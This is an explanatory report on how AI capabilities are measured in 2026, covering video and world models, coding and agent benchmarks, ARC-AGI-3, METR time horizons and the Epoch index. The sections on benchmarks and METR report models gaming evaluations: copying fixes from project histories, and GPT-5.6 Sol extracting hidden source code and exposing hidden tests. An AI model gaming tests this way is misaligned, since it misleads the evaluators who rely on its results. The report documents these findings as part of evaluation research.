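Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026) reports that Google admits the model has trouble with fast sports, rapid changes of script and complex physics. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, for the first version in May, had already listed similar difficulties with complex motion, accurate text and consistency across edits. At that launch Google also advertised a better intuitive understanding of gravity, kinetic energy and fluids, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model*, though a model can improve at physics and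 still be poor at it.

An outside test of the first Omni Flash had similar results. K-Dense gave the model 5 for both visual quality and following instructions, but 1 for readiness to make scientific or educational video. The reviewers found unreliable scientific text, inaccurate physics and unpredictable factual errors, and advised that an expert check every clip. They scored single attempts, with no chance to correct them. One company's review deserves limited weight, but the pattern is plausible, and viewers are less likely to suspect mistakes in a better-looking clip.

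### Simulated worlds

A world model generates an environment that responds to the user. A video generator can work on all the frames of a clip together because the whole clip is settled in advance, but a world model has to produce each frame after the user moves and keep it consistent with all the earlier ones. If someone walks away from a house and returns a minute later, the model must refer back several times per second to what it generated a minute ago, according to Google's statement on Genie 3 in PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google's Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025). At 24 frames per second, a minute is 1,440 frames, and small errors in early frames carry over into later ones.

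Genie 4 is Google DeepMind's newest world model. The company showed it to selected testers on 27 October 2026 and opened it to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan on 18 November. Users explore its worlds with a keyboard and mouse, and can type an instruction at any time to make it rain or add a character. Unlike Genie 3, it generates sound, including spoken replies from characters. Google DeepMind (2025) gave Genie 3's specification as 720p at 24 frames per second, which press reports sometimes attribute to world models in general. The company has not published a resolution or frame rate for Genie 4.

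Accounts of how long a Genie 4 world lasts also conflict. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* says it allows "a few minutes" of continuous interaction. Mynavi News, citing Google's model page, gives about one minute, while The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* says scenes stay consistent for up to two. The one-minute figure fits best with Google's *Genie 4 is now available*, which recommends the older Genie 3 to people who want longer runs, which last three minutes at most.

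Google DeepMind lists several other faults:

- Details and objects drift or change, especially in long sessions or after many edits.
- Interactions between several characters are often inaccurate.
- Real places do not come out exactly right.
- Text is often legible only if the user wrote it into the description of the world.
- Sound is not always accurate.

Google also reports a delay in the camera controls and trouble with intricate physical contact. These are serious limits for one of the main intended uses, training robots and software agents safely and cheaply. Mynavi News reported a demonstration in which Gemini 4 Argon broke a task into steps and passed them to Genie 4 as text, and a simulated humanoid robot played draughts. A robot trained in a simulation where pieces sometimes vanish may learn habits that fail on a real board.

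### Does generated video obey physics?

Google calls the ability to explore unlimited realistic environments a key stepping stone to AGI. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* objected that a model can show a ball rolling convincingly down a hill without understanding physics, and that the lack of understanding shows when a user does something unexpected. The disagreement is partly about what "understand" means, but researchers can test whether a model's predictions are right, which is the part that matters for robots.

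In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Saman Motamed and colleagues tested how well video models predict physical events. They filmed 66 events, such as one object striking another or a liquid pouring, twice each from three angles, which gave 396 clips. A model received the beginning of an event and had to generate the next five seconds. Software then compared where, when and how much things moved in the generated clip and in the real recording. A score of 100% meant that the generated clip was as close to the real recording as two recordings of the same event were to each other.

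No model scored above 30%. OpenAI's Sora scored about 10%, although its clips were the hardest to tell from real footage, so a model can make video that looks real but doesn't behave correctly. Some of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, but the test covered several companies' products, and Google's own models also did badly. The models date from 2024. A few months later, the Chinese start-up Sand AI reported 56% for its MAGI-1 model when it was given several seconds of video to start from. That figure is the developer's own, but it is a large improvement.

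In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues studied why such models fail. They trained video models on simulated balls that moved and collided under simple laws, so they knew the correct answer exactly. The models were accurate for speeds and sizes within the range of their training data but far less accurate outside it, even when they were made larger. They tended to imitate the most similar training example, matching colour before size or speed. This supports TechRadar's argument, at least for small models and simple worlds. A much larger model might still learn the laws, but realistic footage is poor evidence that it has.

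### Can people tell synthetic media from real?

In a study published in 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid matched 400 computer-generated faces with 400 real ones of similar age, sex and race. Each of 315 participants saw 128 of the faces, one at a time, and judged whether they were real. They were right 48.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A second group of 219 people were right only 59% of the time, even after a short lesson on typical flaws and despite being told after each face whether they had been right. Another group rated the synthetic faces as slightly more trustworthy than the real ones.

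Generators have improved since that study and become far easier to use. Results for other media are similar. A 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 studies with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, with about 53% for images, 57% for video and 62% for audio. Sarah Barrington and colleagues (2025) found that people recognised cloned voices as fake about 60% of the time. Fraudsters need listeners to take the clone and the original for the same person, and participants did so in about 80% of cases.

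Even these figures probably overstate how well people do in daily life. Participants know to expect fakes, and often half of what they see is fake. Suppose someone correctly identifies 60% of real clips and 60% of fake ones, and one clip in twenty is fake. Only about 7% of the clips this person calls fake would be fake.

Google puts an invisible watermark, SynthID, in everything that Omni 1.2 Flash, Genie 4 and Gemini 4 Live produce, so software can identify the material as synthetic even when people can't. SynthID identifies only material from systems that use it, so a clip without the watermark may still be synthetic.

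### Developer scores and preference votes

Most of the 2026 figures for speech come from Google, which chose the tests, the settings and the competitors. Developers have less reason to publish tests their products do badly on. Scores can also change because of the software around the model or errors in the test. Demonstrations are weaker evidence than test scores. The clips on Google DeepMind's Genie 4 page are real sessions, but the company shortened them and presents them as illustrations, and outsiders cannot tell how many less impressive ones it left out.

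Many qualities of a picture or film have no correct answer, so developers rely on votes. On sites such as LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees results from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns millions of these choices into ratings. If model A has rating R_A and model B has R_B, the expected share of votes for A is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

With a lead of 50 points, the higher-rated model wins about 57% of comparisons between the two, so a model can top the ranking by a clear margin and still lose more than two comparisons in five.

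Votes measure what people like at first sight, and developers can tune their models to this. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tried 27 private versions on LMArena's chatbot ranking before it released Llama 4, which gave it many chances at a good score. Voters also rarely check facts, so an attractive diagram of the heart with the valves in the wrong place can beat a plain, correct one.

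## Tests of code, computer use and unfamiliar problems

Developers can score code automatically and in large quantities because a program usually either works or fails. They test agents on office software and puzzle games in much the same way. Scores have risen so quickly that some of these tests stopped being useful within about a year.

### How a coding benchmark works

The best-known coding benchmark, *SWE-bench* (2023), contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular open-source Python projects. Each problem starts with a bug or missing feature reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. The model receives the report and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code).

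Software then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The first group failed on the old code and should pass if the patch fixes the fault. The second passed on the old code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

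In one problem, the web framework Django accepted usernames that ended in an invisible line break. Django's programmers fixed this by changing the end of a text pattern from `$` to `\Z` in two places. A model can write a different fix and still pass if the tests check only what the code does.

In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems, or about 45 of them.

### Broken tests and remembered answers

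Models failed some problems early on because the bug reports were vague or the tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the top score on this set was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

OpenAI then examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that accepted only one particular way of writing the code. In a problem from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but that name was not in the problem description, so correct solutions that used any other name failed. Other tests covered work that was not in the description. One description specified a single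 repair to a mathematical function, but the tests came from a patch that had made three.

OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%. If the tests rejected every reasonable solution to those problems, a model without inside knowledge could not score much above 84%, and the best models already scored close to that.

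Some models had learned details of the problems in training, because the projects are public and their code and its history end up in training data. This problem is known as contamination. While working on one Django task, GPT-5.2 recalled a setting from Django's release notes that the hidden tests required but the task description did not. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to test what three models could reproduce from the benchmark, with up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix exactly when given little more than the problem's identification number. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro.

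That recommendation lasted only a few months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but a second audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some again had tests that were too strict, while others had tests so loose that an incomplete repair could pass. A separate audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The two estimates are compatible because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass.

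If 30% of the tasks are broken, loose tests and lucky guesses only partly explain a score of 80.3%. Models also looked up the answers. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' own records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. According to Hyrax (2026), Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, and that its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor sealed the records and restricted internet access. The exact figures deserve some caution because Cursor sells competing models and Hyrax is a software vendor reporting at second hand. But even after the 14-point fall, the model could solve most of the tasks without looking up the answer.

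### Terminal-Bench and its successors

Terminal-Bench tests agents that work by typing commands in a terminal. Version 2.0 had 89 tasks in fields such as software engineering, security and data science, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Each task has a written instruction, an isolated computer environment, a set of tests and a reference solution that proves the task is possible. The agent may have to compile a program, train a small model or repair a badly configured system. People wrote these tasks for the benchmark, which avoids some problems with tests taken from old patches.

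According to Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 34.4% of its trials on version 3.0 of the benchmark and Claude Fable 5 passed 33.8%. Each had about 270 trials, so chance could easily produce a gap this small. The current version is 4.0. AnotherWrapper's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), which ranks 21 models with published scores, listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 first on 24 November 2026, with 70.6%. AnotherWrapper is a third-party site and may have missed a better result.

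The rise from 34.4% to 70.6% does not mean that agents became twice as good. After version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team planned to add tasks and adjust time limits in the next major release. It now numbers its versions like software, and the number indicates whether old results are still valid or need regrading. The team argues that benchmarks contain bugs and need continual maintenance. That is hard to dispute after the SWE-bench audits, but such maintenance makes it harder to compare results over long periods.

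*TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that tasks in terminal benchmarks often differ from developers' everyday work, so a high score may be weak evidence of ability at that work. One response is to take tasks from people's own work, as Terminal-Bench-Science does with 70 workflows from researchers in fields such as biology, physics and engineering. The best result on it, 30% by Claude Opus 5, suggests that skill with a terminal carries over only partly to specialised work.

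### Computer use and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can operate ordinary desktop programs and websites. It has 108 tasks, each of which typically takes a person about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that agents take more than 250 steps per task on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first OSWorld. When agents fail, they have often lost track of a constraint or of information they found earlier, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026).

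Published scores for OSWorld 2.0 include 20.6% and 72.6%. It would be easy to read these as proof of enormous progress, but the first is a full-completion score and the second gives partial credit. *RSIAgent* (2026) sets out the two calculations. Each of N tasks gets a score s between 0 and 1, and then

Partial = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

A single run can produce both numbers. If an agent completes 20.6% of the tasks perfectly and earns an average of 65.5% credit on the rest, its binary score is 20.6% and its partial score is 20.6 + 79.4 × 0.655 = 72.6%. An agent could also get a partial score of 72.6% without completing any task. Scores can also differ because papers use different sets of tasks or give agents different tools. *RSIAgent* reports on only the 82 tasks that work offline, and *LongHorizon-Harness* lets its agent type commands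 as well as use the mouse and keyboard.

Researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities tested GPT-6 Astra on 273 coding tasks with about 8.5 requirements each. Astra met an average of 69.9% of the requirements per task but met all of them in only 26.4% of the tasks, the news site Arab 48 reported in November 2026. If Astra had missed requirements at random, it would have completed only about 5% of the tasks, so its failures must cluster in the harder ones. The researchers built the test from real sessions in which users had struggled with AI tools, so it is probably harder than typical work.

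The score that matters depends on the job. A person who can easily check and finish a draft may save hours with an agent that gets 70% of it right. If nobody checks the work, as when an agent pays bills, partial success is of little use.

Reliability is another problem. In ShellBench, which tests everyday personal tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts, researchers ran each task three times under identical conditions. Astra scored highest but succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. The ranking also depended on the harness. Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but lost to it in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness.

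### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Most coding and office tasks resemble something in a model's training data. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test models on tasks that don't. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment, work out what the objects do, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help little.

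To set the human baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play at a centre in San Francisco. Ten first-time players tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this threshold, not to what a typical person can do. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

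The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by their number of actions and takes roughly the middle one as the baseline, h. If a model needs a actions, its score for the level is

S = (h / a)²

A model that takes 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 25%. The foundation squares the ratio of the baseline to the model's actions so that blind trial and error earns very little, and it stops a model that has used five times the baseline. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning does not lower the score. A model can score slightly above 100% on a level by beating the baseline, but the score for a whole game is capped at 100%. Later levels carry more weight, and in a five-level game the last one is worth a third of the total. The final score is the average over all games.

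The baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level, so it represents people who were fairly good at that game and is harder to match than the average player.

### Two scores for one model

These are the record scores on the foundation's semi-private set, 55 games that it does not publish.

| Date (2026) | Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
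| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The last two scores come from the same model on the same day, and the main difference between the test setups is memory. Under the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses the record instead of cutting it off when it grows too long.

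OpenAI had found the same effect in July, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

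Astra's two headline runs also used different amounts of reasoning, but this explains little of the gap between their scores. At the maximum reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize. With reasoning switched off, it still scored 96.7% with the adapter. At the maximum setting, the adapter run also cost less, about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

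Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The adapter is closer to how OpenAI's customers use Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly rejected a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, accepts settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, as long as the company reports them and the cost (The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*).

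A harness from Duke University, built for particular games, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. In that case, much of the intelligence came from the people who wrote the harness.

Even under the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months. With the adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had wrongly expected models to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded. Researchers still disagree about what held earlier models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the main difficulty is perceiving the scene in a grid of numbers, while the foundation says its tests with handcrafted harnesses rule that out. If perception is the main obstacle, low scores on ARC-AGI-3 are weaker evidence about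 models' ability to learn and plan than its designers intended.

### FrontierMath and saturation

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with definite answers. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of them. By September 2026 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set (reported in Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*). The two scores therefore do not cover exactly the same problems, but the correction cannot explain most of a rise this large.

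FrontierMath is now saturated. A better model could gain less than three points on it, and a small difference between two high-scoring models might come from one problem or one mistake in the answer key. The test also cannot show how far a model's ability exceeds it, just as a school arithmetic exam cannot separate two professional mathematicians. Attention has moved to mathematical problems that nobody has solved.

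### Held-out tests and independent runs

The usual defence against contamination is a held-out test, which developers cannot see or train on. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code licensed from real companies. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%, far below the leading scores on public coding tests. Public tests may overstate the models' ability, or private business code may be harder. The test has only ten tasks, so a model that consistently solved one more would score ten points higher.

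Keeping a benchmark's tasks secret does not prevent a developer from training on similar ones. A company can have a model generate thousands of puzzles in the benchmark's style, check the solutions with a program and train on the correct ones. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its first two tests, deliberately or not. While solving one of their puzzles, Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the colours ARC uses without being told what they were. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them different rules. This makes tuning less effective, but outsiders still cannot tell from a score whether a developer trained its model on similar games.

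Independent runs help check whether a company may have chosen flattering settings or reported its results carelessly. When the Center for AI Safety tested models on SWE-Bench Pro, it first checked its setup by reproducing OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5.4 (CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). That is good evidence that OpenAI reported those figures accurately, but it could not reveal that many of the tasks were broken, because rerunning a faulty test repeats its faults.

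The hardest objection to answer is that nearly all these benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can check, which are also the tasks that developers can most easily train models to do with reinforcement learning. The foundation's paper similarly argues that current models can automate a field when they know enough about it and can get exact feedback on their answers. Much professional work lacks such feedback, because no program can determine whether a legal strategy was wise or a report was worth writing.

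People can judge work of this kind, as they do with the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. For OpenAI's GDPval, professionals write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the results. Human grading takes longer than running a program and costs far more.

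## Measured trends in capability

Benchmarks saturate so quickly that researchers can rarely use a single one to compare models from different years. Two research groups have each tried to put these models on one scale. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, estimates how long a task each model can complete. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single index.

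### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The current method, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt.
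2. A model attempts the same tasks in a harness, six times each, and a program scores the results.
3. Software fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. METR reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

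On METR's original set of 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points determine the whole curve, which gives the chance of success on a task of t minutes as 1/(1 + (t/289)^b). An 80% chance at 27 minutes requires (27/289)^b to equal 0.25, so b is about 0.585. For an eight-hour task, (480/289)^0.585 is about 1.35, so the chance of success is 1/2.35, or 43%. The curve is fairly flat, falling only from 80% to 43% as task length increases about 18-fold.

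An employer will usually care more about the 80% figure. If Opus 4.5 does a hundred tasks of nearly five hours each, about fifty of the results will be wrong, and someone has to find them. With 27-minute tasks, about twenty will be wrong. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but METR does not publish 99% figures because they would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

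A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so their times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project.

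### From minutes to hours

The first five rows of this table come from METR (2026), which used a larger set of 228 tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes on that set.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
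| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The figures for Opus 4.6 are from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and those for Mythos Preview are from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026), so the January values for the newer models are somewhat high.

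The horizon grew at least 270-fold in the three years from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview. That is about eight doublings, or one every four and a half months.

### Why stated doubling times differ

METR's published doubling times range from 89 days to about seven months. At the slow end, the horizon grows between three and four times a year, and at the fast end about 17 times. Most of the difference comes from the period covered and the set of tasks:

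| Models released since | Original tasks | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth has been faster in recent years, so a later starting point gives a shorter doubling time. It also leaves fewer models to fit a line to, which makes the 89-day figure the least certain in the table.

The larger set of tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 35% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. The trend since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR considers the new set better but thinks it measures a slightly different mix of difficulty.

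The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. A plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, and counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that changes every horizon by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. It would change, however, if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the published data cannot rule out.

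The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. OpenAI's models moved through most of that range in 2024, from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o to about 40 for o1. Some of the acceleration that began that year may therefore come from the tasks rather than from faster progress.

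### Why the measure is failing at the top

METR can locate a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to half, only if the model fails a good number of the longer tasks. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. Only 5 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

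This had already happened with Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she did not take its 12-hour figure literally. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent speed-up of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

Cheating has made the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had run in the same standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work that exposed the hidden tests. The estimate depends on what METR does with those attempts:

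- **Count them as failures, METR's usual rule:** 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- **Discard them:** 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- **Count them as successes:** more than 270 hours.

The estimates range from less than a day and a half to nearly seven weeks of work, assuming a 40-hour week. The usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense because a model that cheats has not done the task. But the model might have been able to do it without cheating, so 11.3 hours could be too low. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

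Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update METR published on 20 November 2026, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

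### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objected that the tasks involve no other people or agents, rarely limit resources and seldom penalize mistakes. He also argued that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. The reanalysis showed that errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons, but the tasks' lack of realism affects what the trend means.

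METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. Time horizons also grew exponentially in these areas, but their lengths differed widely. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a model might manage hours of work in one field but only minutes in another.

Data from inside AI companies now allow a more direct comparison. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success on the company's own research tasks rose as follows:

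| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through the middle of each band gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's trend but from a much lower level. By the same rough calculation, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are very little to fit a curve to, and both 80% figures lie far outside the bands, but the estimates suggest that agents' ability to complete longer tasks has improved much faster than their reliability on short ones.

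Ramez Naam, a technology writer, reached a similar conclusion from OpenAI's fuller data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam put the 80% horizon for real work at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes inside Google. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR's comparison uses newcomers to a project, and an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times faster. The remaining factor of at least three or four is probably because real work is much messier.

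### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks without requiring every model to have taken every test. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumes that the model's score on the benchmark will be close to

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Software then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. Epoch can compare two models through the tests they share or, if they share none, through a chain of tests shared with other models. When a benchmark becomes saturated, Epoch can add a harder one and continue the same series.

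The scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a 10-point lead does not mean a model is 10% better at anything. GPT-4 scored about 126, o1 142 and GPT-6 Astra 167.

Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. It rose at about 16 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Astra in September 2026. Public models therefore kept improving at the faster pace of 2024 and 2025, with no clear further acceleration in 2026.

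The acceleration of 2024 may not apply to all kinds of work. Epoch AI found it on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, but that test had too little early data for a firm conclusion.

Naam reports a rule of thumb that a gain of about five ECI points goes with one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 to 16 points a year, the horizon would double roughly every four months, close to the rate METR found for models since 2023. The agreement is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because both measures rely heavily on tasks that a program can score.

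The evidence for acceleration in 2026 comes mainly from models the public cannot use. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which METR examined during an 11-week investigation of the company. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic's scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, acknowledged that a single jump at Mythos could explain the public models' results, but argued that the unreleased models' results rule this out.

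Naam attributes much of the gain in Anthropic's public models to catching up with competitors. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while, so one company's record is weak evidence about the whole industry. Outsiders also cannot fully check the case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

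### Compute, efficiency and spending

Developers have obtained these gains partly by using more computation and partly by using it better. The best-known estimates of how fast each is growing date from 2024:

- **Training compute:** Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train leading models grows four to five times a year.
- **Algorithmic efficiency:** Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text halves about every eight months, which is a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Their interval of 5 to 14 months allows anything from 1.8 to 5.3 times.
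- **Spending:** Ben Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016.

Gains in compute and efficiency multiply each other. If compute grows 4.5 times in a year and each operation achieves 2.8 times as much, the effect is the same as using nearly 13 times as much compute with the old methods. Growth in spending is already counted in this figure, because spending pays for the compute. Compute has grown faster than spending because chips deliver more computation per dollar and training runs have become longer.

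Training costs do not include the growing expense of running models. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, up 62% from September, though one month's growth does not establish a trend. Spending on running models can also improve models when agents help with research.

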